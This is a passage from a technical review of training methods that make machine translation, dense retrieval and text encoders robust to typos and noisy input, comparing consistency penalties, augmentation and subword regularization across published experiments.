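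This penalty uses the correct preceding words, so it never trains the model to continue from its own words. In actual use, the decoder continues from what it has already written, so if it writes "bus", the rest of the translation has to follow from "bus".

### A discriminator for encoder states

Cheng, Tu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Robust Neural Machine Translation*, matched encoder states without aligning them. They trained a second network, the discriminator, to tell clean states from noisy ones, and trained the encoder to make that impossible. Their objective has three losses:

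$$J = L_{\text{true}}(x, y) + \alpha\, L_{\text{inv}}(x, x') + \beta\, L_{\text{noisy}}(x', y)$$

L_true and L_noisy are the label losses on the clean and noisy copies. L_inv, the invariance loss, replaces a fixed distance such as squared L2. The whole objective is therefore a version of combined training.

The discriminator reads the encoder states of one sentence and outputs D, its estimate of the probability that the sentence was clean. With H and H′ for the states of the two copies, the invariance loss is

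$$L_{\text{inv}} = -\log D(H) - \log\big(1 - D(H')\big)$$

If the discriminator gives 0.9 for the clean copy and 0.2 for the noisy one, the loss is 0.105 + 0.223 = 0.329. If it can only guess, it gives 0.5 for both, and the loss rises to 1.386, or 0.693 per copy. The discriminator learns to lower this loss and the encoder learns to raise it.

Training proceeds as follows:

1. Train the translation model on clean text until it converges.
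2. Make one noisy copy of each source sentence.
3. Run the encoder on both copies and pass the states to the discriminator, a small convolutional network that accepts sequences of any length.
4. Run the decoder on both copies and compute the two label losses against the same reference translation.
5. Update all the weights at once, but multiply the gradient of L_inv by −1 before it reaches the encoder. The same step then improves the discriminator and makes the encoder harder to read.

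In a grid search, α = β = 1 worked best. After about 100,000 steps, the invariance loss settled near 0.68, close to the 0.693 expected from random guessing.

That value shows that the discriminator could no longer separate clean from noisy sentences, but not that each noisy sentence had the same states as its clean copy. The discriminator receives one sentence at a time, so an encoder could also prevent it from separating the two kinds by giving a noisy sentence the states of a different clean sentence. The label losses discourage this because the decoder would then produce the wrong translation. A loss on the distance between the two copies' states would also penalize it.

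Typos would add another complication, because they produce extra tokens and rare fragments that the discriminator could easily rely on, even though these have little to do with meaning.

Cheng and colleagues used two kinds of noise, both applied to whole words rather than letters. The first replaces a fifth of the words in each sentence, with a minimum of one. The second adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every word embedding.

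The word replacement is meant to favor words of similar meaning. The printed formula makes the probability of each replacement proportional to exp(cos), where cos is the cosine similarity between the two words' embeddings. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so the most similar word is at most e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as the least similar one. With a vocabulary of about 30,000 entries, nearly all draws would be unrelated words. If the code follows the formula, this noise often changes the meaning of a sentence, unlike a mild typo.

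### What the invariance loss added

Cheng and colleagues removed losses one at a time from a Chinese-English system trained with word replacement. The table gives BLEU scores on the validation set.

| Clean label loss | Noisy label loss | Invariance loss | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | no | 41.38 |
| yes | no | yes | 41.91 |
| no | yes | no | 42.20 |
| yes | yes | no | 42.93 |
| yes | yes | yes | 43.57 |

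The invariance loss added 0.53 points without the noisy label loss and 0.64 with it. The noisy label loss added 1.55 points without the invariance loss and 1.66 with it. The noisy label loss therefore helped almost three times as much, but combining the two helped more than using either alone. In the news classifier of Liu, Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, matching word vectors added almost nothing to augmentation, possibly because the classifier's penalty compared isolated words, while the translation system's discriminator trains the whole encoder on sentences in context.

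The scores in the table are weaker evidence than they appear. They were measured on clean sentences, so they reflect general translation quality, not resistance to noise. They also come from the set that Cheng and colleagues used to tune the weights and select the best model.

That selection matters because training was unstable. After the switch from ordinary training to the three losses, BLEU fell by as much as 7 points, then recovered and kept oscillating. Picking the best point on an oscillating curve raises the reported score, especially for a run that swings more widely. A difference of 0.64 could be partly due to this effect.

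The full method improved translation on data not used in the selection. Average BLEU over five Chinese-English test sets rose from 40.4 to 42.2 with word replacement and to 43.0 with Gaussian noise. On English-German, it rose from 24.06 to 25.17 and 25.26, respectively.

Cheng and colleagues also damaged the validation sentences by replacing, swapping or deleting whole words. With five words replaced per sentence, the ordinary model scored 21.03, the model trained with Gaussian noise scored 24.57, and the model trained with word replacement scored 30.42. Training noise helped most when it resembled the test noise. Cheng and colleagues did not repeat the ablation on damaged text, so it is unknown how much of this resistance came from the invariance loss.

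All of this evidence applies to typos only by analogy. Replacing a word removes information that the decoder must guess from context, whereas a misspelled word still contains most of its original letters.

### Harder noise with label losses only

A year later, *Robust Neural Machine Translation with Doubly Adversarial Inputs* (Cheng, Jiang and Macherey, 2019) dropped the discriminator and improved the noise by looking for word replacements that raise the translation loss. The method trains on the altered sentence with the correct translation, and has no term that compares the two copies.

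For each source word chosen for replacement, a language model proposes ten words that fit the context. The method picks the one whose embedding lies closest to the direction that increases the loss. It then alters the decoder's input in the same way, concentrating on the words that depend most on the changed source words. This trains the decoder to continue from a partly wrong translation, which a penalty computed with correct preceding words does not do.

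They also rebuilt the discriminator method on a Transformer, which had by then replaced recurrent networks. The table gives BLEU scores on the Chinese-English validation set, with some source words replaced by similar ones.

| Training | Clean | 5% replaced | 15% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.59 | 41.54 | 35.71 |
| Discriminator and both label losses | 45.78 | 42.90 | 38.46 |
| Adversarial inputs, label losses only | 46.95 | 44.20 | 39.89 |

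The model trained on adversarial inputs with label losses alone translated best at every noise level, and its translations changed least when noise was added. Cheng, Jiang and Macherey replaced 15% of the words and scored each model's output against its own output on clean text. Ordinary training scored 52.5, the discriminator method 56.1 and adversarial inputs 60.7. A model trained without an explicit consistency term can therefore be more consistent than one trained with such a term.

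However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of the penalty, because the noise also differs. Most of the improvement came from the altered decoder input, which the older method lacks. Removing the altered decoder input lowered the score on clean text from 46.95 to 45.23. Altered source sentences added only 0.15 points alone and 0.69 when combined with the altered decoder input. Nobody added a penalty to the adversarial inputs, so combining the two may still help.

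### Matching the decoder's predictions

*Bi-SimCut* (Gao, He and colleagues, 2022) tested output matching in the decoder. Its method, SimCut, makes the second copy by setting randomly chosen word embeddings to zero in both the source sentence and the decoder's input. It then applies stability training, adding the KL divergence between the decoder's two predictions to the label loss on the clean copy.

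SimCut simplifies an earlier method, Token Cutoff, which includes a label loss on the damaged copy and uses a measure related to the JS divergence. On German-English, SimCut scored 37.81 and Token Cutoff 37.61. On English-German, the scores were 30.98 and 30.89. Removing the label loss on the damaged copy apparently did no harm, unlike in the tagging experiments, though the two methods also differ in their distance measure.

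SimCut lets the penalty change both predictions. When Gao and colleagues added a stop-gradient to hold the clean prediction fixed, BLEU fell from 37.81 to 36.91 on German-English and from 30.98 to 30.29 on English-German. Another method improved by 0.74 and 0.24 points when they removed its stop-gradient. Letting the penalty change the clean prediction can make a classifier less confident in the right answer, but this may help when a model with only 160,000 training pairs is overfitting. For translation, a run without the stop-gradient is worth including from the start.

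Gao and colleagues also replaced words in the German test sentences with random words. Their comparison includes R-Drop, which runs an unaltered sentence through the model twice and penalizes the differences caused by dropout. It also includes a model trained on randomly replaced words with only label losses.

| German-English BLEU | Clean | 10% of words replaced | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 34.99 | 25.70 | 9.29 |
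| Word replacement, labels only | 35.67 | 27.24 | 8.43 |
| R-Drop | 37.30 | 27.19 | 10.11 |
| SimCut | 37.81 | 27.93 | 9.88 |

SimCut has the best score on both clean and noisy text, which Gao and colleagues describe as high robustness. But noise lowers its BLEU score slightly more than the ordinary model's, so its lead on noisy text comes from translating better in general. The model trained on replaced words loses the least, although it starts from a lower score.

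On the validation set, the ordinary model peaked after about 150 minutes on one GPU, while SimCut was still improving after 1,500 minutes. A comparison that gives every method the same short schedule would underestimate how much the consistency penalty helps.

### Two ways to split the same words

The noise in these experiments changes words. Other researchers leave the letters unchanged but change how the tokenizer splits them, which is closer to one effect of a typo.

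*Subword Regularization* (Kudo, 2018) introduced the idea of training translation systems on varied splits of the same text. A tokenizer normally splits a word the same way each time, but its vocabulary allows other splits. Kudo's method randomly draws a new split each time the model sees a sentence, favoring likely ones. BPE-dropout varies the splits in byte-pair encoding, which starts from single letters and merges neighboring pieces in a learned order. BPE-dropout randomly skips some of these merges, leaving words in smaller pieces.

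In *Multi-view Subword Regularization*, Wang, Ruder and Neubig added a consistency penalty to subword regularization, pairing the standard split of each text with a random one. They wanted a model fine-tuned on English to work in other languages, where the tokenizer breaks words into more pieces. For example, the tokenizer of XLM-R, one of the models they used, keeps "excitement" whole but splits its German equivalent into "Auf", "re" and "gung".

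A typo also breaks a word into pieces, so a model that handles such pieces well should handle typos better. Some of the results support this. In name tagging, the full method's advantage over random splits alone was largest on words split into five or more pieces. Removing the penalty also tended to hurt performance more in languages whose words are split into many pieces. However, none of the tasks involved translation or misspelled text.

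*Deterministic Reversible Data Augmentation for Neural Machine Translation* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) applies the same comparison to translation and tests it on real character noise. The method, DRDA, splits each source sentence once with a vocabulary of 10,000 pieces and once with 5,000. Its training loss is the sum of both label losses and a symmetric KL penalty with a weight of 5, which did best on the validation set. Other weights, including zero, lowered BLEU by up to 2 points, so the penalty improved translation of clean text.

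For the noisy test, each letter of the German source had a 1% chance of being deleted, being replaced or having a character inserted next to it. None of the models had been trained on misspelled text.

| German-English BLEU | Clean | With typos | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 35.26 | 32.19 | 3.07 |
| R-Drop | 37.40 | 34.34 | 3.06 |
| DRDA, two fixed splits with penalty | 37.90 | 34.94 | 2.96 |
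| Kudo's random splits, no penalty | 36.14 | 34.55 | 1.59 |
| BPE-dropout, no penalty | 36.54 | 35.00 | 1.54 |

BPE-dropout, which splits words into subwords at random, halved the drop in score caused by typos without lowering the score on clean text. R-Drop and DRDA raised the clean score by more than two points, but typos lowered their scores almost as much as the ordinary model's. BPE-dropout and DRDA scored equally well on misspelled text. *Evaluating Robustness to Input Perturbations for Neural Machine Translation* (2020) also found that random splits make translation more robust.

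Yao and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' embeddings. After BPE-dropout, the nearest neighbors of "good" included "go" and "god". This can cause mistranslations, but it also puts a misspelling near the right word. After ordinary training or DRDA, the neighbors of "good" were words with related meanings, such as "great" and "nice".

The average cosine similarity between a whole word's embedding and the sum of its pieces' embeddings, for example "background" compared with "back" plus "ground", was 0.24 for ordinary training, 0.46 for BPE-dropout and 0.77 for DRDA. The penalty brought correct splits of a word into closer agreement, as intended, but the DRDA model was not the least affected by typos. Agreement learned from the noise in training carries over only partly to the noise in use.

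In their results, the method of Wang, Ruder and Neubig scored 37.47 on the clean test, compared with 36.54 for BPE-dropout alone. R-Drop scored 37.40 without changing how words are split, so much of the gain on clean text may come from training the model to make consistent predictions under dropout, whether or not the text is varied.

### Characters that look identical

In *Robust Neural Machine Translation for Abugidas by Glyph Perturbation*, Kaing, Ding and colleagues (2024) used a penalty and actual character noise to train a system that translates Bengali, Hindi, Myanmar, Khmer, Lao and Thai into English. These languages use abugidas, scripts in which each syllable consists of a consonant with vowel signs and other marks attached. A computer stores the marks as separate characters, and repeating a mark, reordering two marks or splitting one mark into two may change the stored text without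 changing how it looks on screen.

A human reader would translate the text the same way with or without this noise, but the noise can severely hurt a translation model. A model trained the ordinary way scored 25.5 on clean Hindi and 8.2 on perturbed Hindi.

The loss follows Wang, Ruder and Neubig:

$$L = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log p(y \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log p(y \mid x') + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x')\big)$$

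with λ = 0.2, which equals a weight of 0.4 in the combined objective used so far.

In the first penalty run, x′ is the same text with a random split. In two further runs, x′ also contains lookalike characters. One run identifies lookalikes by comparing images of the characters, and the other by counting the marks in each character. The BLEU scores in the table are averages over the six languages.

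| Training | Clean | Perturbed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.00 | 12.50 | 7.50 |
| Random splits | 20.62 | 16.37 | 4.25 |
| Random splits, penalty | 22.67 | 18.45 | 4.22 |
| Random splits, penalty, lookalikes by image | 22.33 | 18.98 | 3.35 |
| Random splits, penalty, lookalikes by count | 22.32 | 19.02 | 3.30 |

Adding the penalty to random splits raised BLEU on perturbed text by 1.6 to 3.0 points in all six languages. The largest gain was in Hindi, from 11.0 to 14.0. On clean text, BLEU rose by 1.8 to 2.4 points. These gains are substantial for low-resource translation.

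On average, though, clean and perturbed text both gained two points, so the penalty left the loss from noise almost unchanged. Random splits had already cut that loss from 7.50 to 4.25, and training on lookalikes cut it by almost another point. As in the German-English experiments, the penalty improved translation overall, while exposure to altered text reduced the loss from noise.

Two gaps in the design limit what the study can show about the penalty. No run trains on lookalike characters with label losses only, so the last two rows have no plain augmentation baseline. The penalty run may also differ from the random-split run by more than the penalty. If the random-split run trained only on random splits, as in the work of Wang, Ruder and Neubig, the penalty run also added a label loss on the standard split. A run with λ = 0 and both label losses would fill the second gap, and the same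 run with lookalikes would fill the first.

Since these characters look identical, software could also convert them to one standard sequence before translation. Kaing and colleagues did not compare their method with this approach, which would not work for ordinary typos.

### Large multilingual models

All the systems above are small by current standards, and most learned a single language pair from limited data. *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?* (Peters and Martins, 2024) compares OPUS, a family of single-pair models, with three larger systems. NLLB is a translation model for 202 languages, Tower is a language model tuned for translation, and GPT-3.5 is an older general-purpose model from OpenAI.

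The researchers measured quality with COMET, a trained metric that scores translations on a scale of roughly 0 to 100. They introduced errors into 10% to 100% of the source words and fitted a line to the decline in scores. The line's slope is an estimate of how many points a model would lose if every word contained an error. The table gives the results for English-French.

| Model | Clean COMET | Slope, swapped letters | Slope, keyboard typos |
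|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 87.74 | −71.0 | −73.4 |
| NLLB, 3.3 billion parameters | 88.11 | −21.8 | −25.1 |
| Tower, 7 billion | 88.79 | −18.7 | −27.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.83 | −4.5 | −8.2 |

The four systems differ by about one point on clean text and by dozens of points on misspelled text. Neither NLLB nor Tower used any technique meant to make it robust. The cause of the difference remains unclear, but model size and number of languages do not fully explain it. M2M, a multilingual model with 1.2 billion parameters, degraded nearly as much as OPUS, while a version of NLLB with 1.3 billion did about as well as the larger version.

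A team that can choose its model will probably gain more resistance to typos by switching from a single-pair system to a large one than by using any loss function discussed here. A large model also makes fewer typo-related errors for a consistency penalty to correct, and doubling its fine-tuning compute adds more computation than it would for a smaller model.

However, *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* found that typos still lowered the performance of 18 open language models, particularly on generation and reasoning tasks. Typos harmed translation into English more than translation from English, and they tended to do more harm in languages with little training data.

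Training a multilingual system on typos in one language may not make it robust to typos in others. *Is Robustness Transferable across Languages in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation?* (2023) trained multilingual systems on noise in a single translation direction. Robustness to word-level noise carried over to other directions more readily than robustness to character-level noise, such as typos. The training data should therefore include typos in every source language that matters.

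Very few translation studies from 2025 and 2026 seem to apply a consistency penalty under real character noise, and there is no clear test on a large multilingual model. Recent work on noisy text uses simpler methods. For example, *Automatic Correction of Writing Anomalies in Hausa Texts* (2025) corrects the source before translation. With NLLB, BLEU was 36.46 on the original Hausa sentences, 26.88 on noisy versions and 30.54 after correction, a recovery of 38% of the loss. The correction sometimes changed the meaning of a phrase, and the error carried over into the translation.

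*Neural Machine Translation for Coptic-French* (2025) uses plain augmentation to prepare its models for damaged manuscripts. Each affected character has a 2% chance of deletion, a 2% chance of a swap with its neighbor and a 10% chance of replacement by a similar-looking character. Models trained with little or no noise lost around 20% of their score on the noisiest test, while models trained with a lot of noise lost 6% on average. But the models trained with little noise translated clean text better.

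A penalty might ease this trade-off, because it consistently raised clean scores in the low-resource experiments. But keeping a clean copy of every sentence, with its own label loss, alongside the noisy one is simpler and worth trying first.

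## Training a search model for misspelled queries

A dense retrieval system uses an encoder such as BERT to turn every passage in a collection into a vector, and it stores these vectors in an index. The encoder also turns each incoming query into a vector, and the system ranks the passages by their similarity to it, usually the dot product or cosine of the two vectors. A typo changes the query's vector but not the stored passage vectors, so it can change the ranking. Training therefore has to keep the ranking stable, rather than a predicted class as in classification.

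Misspelled queries are a significant part of the traffic to commercial search engines, according to *Typos-aware Bottlenecked Pre-Training for Robust Dense Retrieval* (Zhuang, Shou and colleagues, 2023). Queries are easy to damage because they are short. In *CharacterBERT and Self-Teaching for Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers*, Zhuang and Zuccon (2022) put one typo in each test query of MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million web passages with queries from Bing. BERT's tokenizer splits these queries into seven tokens on average, and a single typo usually changed two or three of them. For a retriever trained only on clean queries, the typos lowered MRR@10, which is higher when a relevant passage ranks nearer the top, from .325 to .136.

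### Three ways to compare the queries

During training, the model scores a limited set of candidate passages, much as a classifier scores classes, but the set changes with every batch. In Zhuang and Zuccon's experiments, each set contained the relevant passage and 127 others.

Zhuang and Zuccon's method, self-teaching, is stability training with output matching. The label loss covers only the clean query, and a penalty compares the two queries' probabilities over the same passages:

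$$L = -\ln p_y + \sum_j q_j \ln\frac{q_j}{p_j}$$

Here p_j and q_j are the probabilities of passage j for the clean and the misspelled query, and y is the relevant passage. A stop-gradient holds p fixed in the penalty. Zhuang and Zuccon found that this made training more stable and the results slightly better. As printed in their paper, the penalty is KL(q‖p), whose gradient fades when the model is confidently wrong on the misspelled query. They did not report testing the opposite order, KL(p‖q).

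A made-up example with three passages shows how the penalty differs from a label. Passage A has the label, passage B also answers the query but has no label, and passage C is irrelevant. The last two columns show how each term pushes the misspelled query's scores.

| Passage | Clean query | Misspelled query | Push from label | Push from penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, relevant and labeled | 0.60 | 0.40 | +0.60 | +0.51 |
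| B, relevant but unlabeled | 0.35 | 0.10 | −0.10 | +0.21 |
| C, irrelevant | 0.05 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.72 |

Both terms raise A and lower C. The label loss lowers B because it treats every unlabeled passage as wrong, but the penalty raises B because the model ranks B highly for the clean query.

Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas (2022), in *Analysing the Robustness of Dual Encoders for Dense Retrieval Against Misspellings*, compare the query vectors directly. Let h be the vector of the clean query, h′ that of its misspelled copy, and h_k the vectors of other queries. Their contrastive loss is

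$$L_{\text{con}} = -\ln \frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(h,\,h')}}{e^{\mathrm{sim}(h,\,h')} + \sum_k e^{\mathrm{sim}(h,\,h_k)}}$$

The loss falls as the misspelled query moves toward its clean form and as other queries move away from that clean form. This discourages collapse, in which the encoder gives every query the same vector. With 15 other queries, the loss under collapse would be ln 16, or 2.77, whereas a squared L2 distance would be zero. But every similarity in the formula involves the clean query, so no term directly pushes the misspelled query away from the other queries.

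The dual self-teaching of Tasawong and colleagues adds such a push by having each passage also rank the queries in the batch. Suppose a typo turns "capital of australia" into "capital of austrlia", and the new vector lands near "capital of austria". A passage about Canberra should still prefer the misspelled Australian query to the misspelled versions of other queries. The loss has four terms:

$$L = (1-\beta)\big[(1-\gamma)\,\ell_P + \gamma\,\ell_Q\big] + \beta\big[(1-\sigma)\,\mathrm{KL}_P + \sigma\,\mathrm{KL}_Q\big]$$

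The label loss ℓ_P trains the model to rank passages for a clean query, and ℓ_Q trains it to rank clean queries for a passage. KL_P and KL_Q compare the rankings for clean and misspelled queries in the same two directions. No label loss covers the misspelled queries, so this is still stability training. The weights β, γ and σ are tuned on development data.

### Results against augmentation

Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas tested their contrastive loss with and without augmentation. The table gives MRR@10 on MS MARCO queries with typos in random words, and with typos only in words that also appear in the relevant passage. These words are typically names.

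| Training | Typos in random words | Typos in shared words |
|---|---|---|
| Clean queries only | .151 | .105 |
| Augmentation | .220 | .165 |
| Contrastive loss | .194 | .124 |
| Both | .228 | .176 |

The contrastive loss alone helped much less than augmentation, but adding it to augmentation raised the score by another .008 for random words and .011 for shared ones. The combined method's lead was also larger when the misspelled word was rarer in the training queries, which suggests that the contrastive loss helps most with words that have few labeled examples.

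However, the augmentation run trained on either the clean or the misspelled version of each query, chosen with equal probability. The combined run applied a label loss to both versions, so some of its small advantage may come from the extra labeled query.

The combined method also outperformed deleting the misspelled word before giving the query to an ordinary model, so it does more than teach the model to ignore strange words. Deletion was competitive when the word carried little information, but for important words it was worse than leaving the typo in place.

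Tasawong and colleagues retrained the competing methods with the same settings, using both BERT and CharacterBERT, a version of BERT that builds one vector per word from its letters, so a typo cannot split a word into several tokens. The first two score columns show MRR@10 on MS MARCO queries with synthetic typos. The last two show nDCG@10 on 60 real misspelled queries. nDCG@10 is higher when the most relevant passages are ranked highest in the top ten.

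| Training | BERT, synthetic | CharacterBERT, synthetic | BERT, real | CharacterBERT, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean queries only | .143 | .162 | .276 | .268 |
| Augmentation | .227 | .258 | .398 | .414 |
| Augmentation and contrastive loss | .234 | .263 | .387 | .466 |
| Self-teaching | .237 | .274 | .392 | .469 |
| Dual self-teaching | .260 | .288 | .432 | .529 |

On clean MS MARCO queries, BERT scored between .331 and .336 with every method, and CharacterBERT between .321 and .332. BERT scored .107 lower on misspelled queries than on clean ones when trained with augmentation, and .076 lower when trained with dual self-teaching. CharacterBERT helped little on its own, but it improved the results of every method that trained on typos.

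The 60 real queries come from a log of AOL searches. Zhuang and Zuccon chose equal numbers for each of four types of typo, took the corrections from an existing collection and judged about 64 passages per query. On these queries, BERT with the contrastive loss or self-teaching scored slightly below augmentation, but with CharacterBERT both scored more than .05 above it. Such reversals are unsurprising with only 60 queries. Dual self-teaching scored highest with both encoders, but its nDCG@10 was significantly better than the second-best method's only with CharacterBERT. The judgments cover passages that the seven retrievers in the original study ranked in their top ten. Other good passages that a later method finds don't count towards its score, so the test may understate its quality.

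Zhuang and Zuccon also used these queries to estimate when typo training is worthwhile. CharacterBERT with self-teaching did better than an ordinary BERT retriever once 8% of the queries contained typos, and the difference became statistically significant at about 30%.

### Which part of dual self-teaching helps

Tasawong and colleagues removed terms from the loss and retrained the BERT version with 40 misspelled copies of each query.

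| Terms in the loss | MRR@10, misspelled | MRR@10, clean |
|---|---|---|
| All four | .260 | .336 |
| Without KL_Q | .257 | .335 |
| Without ℓ_Q | .251 | .337 |
| Without KL_Q and ℓ_Q | .249 | .336 |
| Without KL_P | .228 | .326 |
| Without ℓ_P | .087 | .114 |

Removing the penalty on passage rankings lowers the score from .260 to .228, about the level of augmentation, while removing the penalty on query rankings lowers it by only .003. The label loss ℓ_Q contributes more than the query-ranking penalty, although it never uses a misspelled query. Tasawong and colleagues explain that it separates the clean queries from one another, which indirectly helps their misspelled copies. No run removes both penalties or adds a label loss on the misspelled queries, so the ablation cannot show what the penalties would add to augmentation.

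The main comparison has a further confound, because dual self-teaching used up to 40 noisy copies per query and the other methods used one. The ablation and the copy-count study described earlier make it possible to separate most of this effect:

| MRR@10, misspelled queries | 1 copy | 40 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | .227 | not tested |
| Self-teaching | .237 | .249 |
| Dual self-teaching | .251 | .260 |

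When both methods use one copy, dual self-teaching still leads augmentation by .024, compared with .033 in the main comparison, so the extra copies account for about a quarter of the lead. They account for roughly half of dual self-teaching's lead over ordinary self-teaching, although the weights in the .249 run may differ from those in the original method. Augmentation with 40 copies might close some of the remaining gap with dual self-teaching.

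### Several misspellings as positives

The contrastive loss uses one misspelled copy at a time as the positive, the example that should move closer. In 2024, Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas replaced it with a loss that uses all K copies at once:

$$L_{\text{multi}} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \ln \frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(h,\,h'_k)}}{e^{\mathrm{sim}(h,\,h'_k)} + \sum_m e^{\mathrm{sim}(h,\,h_m)}}$$

Each misspelled copy competes with the other queries but not with the other copies of its own query. This idea was applied to three methods, using 40 copies of each query.

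| Method | One positive | Several positives |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive loss, no augmentation | .170 | .178 |
| Label losses in both directions | .140 | .213 |
| Dual self-teaching | .259 | .261 |

The original method trains the model to match each passage only with its clean query. The new version also counts the misspelled queries as correct answers, which amounts to augmentation in the passage-to-query direction and explains the large gain in the second row.

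Adding the same labels to dual self-teaching raised MRR@10 by only .002, though the share of relevant passages ranked in the top 1,000 rose from .893 to .902. The penalties already provide most of the benefit of these labels. But adding the penalties to a model already trained with the labels raised MRR@10 from .213 to .261, a much larger gain than in the classification experiments.

Among these search studies, this comes closest to removing the penalty while keeping labeled typos. But the labels train the model to match a passage to the right misspelled query. The test requires the reverse, finding the right passage for a misspelled query, and only the penalty trains the model to do that on typos. A conclusive test would apply a label loss to the misspelled queries in both directions, keep all 40 copies, and compare runs with and without the two KL terms.

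### Why a penalty may suit rankings

Stability training did worse than augmentation in most of the tagging comparisons by Namysl and colleagues, but here it did better with both encoders on synthetic typos. Incomplete labels are a plausible reason for the difference. MS MARCO's development set lists an average of 1.1 relevant passages per query. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 95.4 for TREC DL 19, which has 43 queries on the same collection and much fuller judgments. Many passages that training treats as wrong are probably like passage B in the example. The clean query's scores contain information about these passages that the single label lacks.

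When a two-class classifier is confident and correct on the clean text, its prediction adds almost nothing to the label. A ranking over 128 candidate passages can still show which of the other 127 come close, unless the softmax puts nearly all its probability on one passage.

Small errors also do more harm in search than in classification. A classifier's output stays correct as long as the text's vector remains on the right side of the boundary between classes. In a collection of 8.8 million passages, many lie close to the relevant one, so a small shift in the query's vector can push the relevant passage out of the top ten.

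Self-teaching may have come out ahead simply because the augmentation baseline was weak. That baseline saw each query in only one version per pass, while Namysl and colleagues put a label loss on both copies of every sentence. In the shared setup, self-teaching leads the baseline by .010 with BERT and .016 with CharacterBERT, so a baseline with labels on both versions could remove much of the difference.

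### Newer embedding models and spelling correction

Recent retrievers often use a large language model as the encoder, and typos affect many of them less than they affect older retrievers. Li and colleagues misspelled one keyword per MS MARCO query and measured the relative loss in nDCG@10. Contriever, a BERT-style encoder from 2022, lost about 42%, and the newer BGE-M3 lost about 17%. Three general-purpose retrievers built on language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters lost 6 to 12%. On a set of Google queries, the loss fell from 17.4% for the smallest Qwen3 embedding model to 10.1% for the largest.

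By comparison, typos still reduced the MRR@10 of the BERT retriever with dual self-teaching by 23%. The two metrics differ, but replacing the encoder probably helps more than replacing the loss. *When Claims Evolve* (2025) found a similar contrast in searches with edited misinformation claims. Typos lowered average precision by 8 to 14 points for a small embedding model, but by less than 1 point for a model based on Mistral, a large language model.

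Making a retriever larger does not fully protect it from typos. In tests by Li and colleagues, two reasoning retrievers with 4 and 8 billion parameters lost about 27%. Across seven models, those whose passage vectors were crowded together lost more. But Li and colleagues did not make a small Qwen3 model consistently more robust by training it to spread its passage vectors apart. Separation alone is apparently not enough, and dual self-teaching also ties each misspelled query to its clean form.

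Training a newer encoder on misspelled queries has brought modest gains. In *QE-RAG*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a BGE retriever on data with 20% misspelled queries, using label losses and no consistency penalty. A language model then answered questions using the retrieved passages. The average F1 score of its answers rose from 34.39 to 35.08 when 40% of the questions had typos, and from 41.84 to 42.33 on clean questions, so little of the gain was specific to typos.

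*Multilingual Semantic Retrieval for Apple Music Search* (Aggarwal, Le and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes a multilingual encoder with 305 million parameters for a current commercial system. The training combines two losses. A contrastive loss, with a weight of 0.2, pairs a failed query with the successful one that the same user typed next. A label loss between queries and songs or other items has a weight of 0.8. Adding the contrastive loss raised the share of searches with the right item in the top ten from .54 to .56.

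In a separate, smaller experiment, removing pairs that labeled a failed query with the item the user eventually chose raised the same measure slightly, from .36 to .37. Aggarwal and colleagues regard such labels as weak because the user never chose the item in response to the failed query. With real search logs, it may be safer to assume that two queries mean the same thing than that an item answers the failed one. But the contrastive loss also added new pairs of queries, so comparing them may not account for all of its gain.

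Correcting the query before the search is a strong alternative to all these methods. Zhuang and Zuccon put Microsoft's spelling checker in front of an ordinary BERT retriever and reached .303 on misspelled MS MARCO queries, compared with .263 for CharacterBERT with self-teaching. On the 60 real queries, the scores were .716 and .473. A simple rule-based checker reached only .231 on the misspelled MS MARCO queries and lowered the score on clean ones from .325 to .276 by changing words that were already right. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a language model fine-tuned to correct queries raised the F1 score further, from 35.08 to 37.52, while an ordinary language model asked to do the same made the answers worse.

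A good spelling checker may therefore help more than a consistency penalty, and none of these studies combined the two. But some errors are hard for a checker to catch. Apple Music users typed "gnarly by cat's eye" to find the song "Gnarly" by the group KATSEYE. Every word in that query is spelled correctly, and the old keyword search found nothing. The new system finds the right artist.

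## Tuning a text encoder toward its own clean embeddings

Many systems feed vectors from one text encoder to several components, such as a topic classifier, a duplicate detector and a search index. Training the encoder on typos for one component changes its vectors, and the other components may then work badly until someone retrains or rebuilds them. Campos and colleagues used a frozen copy of their search model to keep query vectors close to stored document vectors. Matching a frozen copy can also be the whole training objective.

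### A frozen copy as the target

Let f₀ be the original encoder, which stays frozen, and let f be a second copy that training can change. At each step, f₀ encodes the clean text and f encodes the misspelled version. Training updates f to reduce

$$L = \lVert f(x') - f_0(x) \rVert^2$$

This method matches the encoder's representations to fixed targets and needs no labels. Because the target vectors differ between texts and keep their length, the encoder can't lower the loss by mapping every text to the same vector or by shrinking its vectors.

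Existing classifiers also take vectors of clean text as input, so f(x) must stay close to f₀(x). Training only on misspelled texts doesn't ensure this, so either some training texts have to remain unaltered or the loss needs a second term, ‖f(x) − f₀(x)‖².

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) developed this loss for images in *Robust CLIP*. CLIP is a pair of encoders that map images and captions into a shared vector space, and many systems that answer questions about pictures use its image encoder. The method searches for the small pixel change that moves an image's vector furthest from its original position, then trains the encoder to map the changed image back to that position. The search includes the unaltered image, so a low loss also keeps clean vectors close to their original positions.

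Their experiments compare this method with TeCoA, an earlier method that trained the same encoder on altered ImageNet pictures with their correct classes, which is a form of augmentation. Each encoder's vectors then went into LLaVA, a model that describes pictures and answers questions about them, which was not retrained. LLaVA's average score on four unaltered test sets was 76.2 with the original encoder, 61.6 after training with labels and 71.1 after matching the frozen copy. Under attack, the scores were 2.3, 28.3 and 33.2, respectively.

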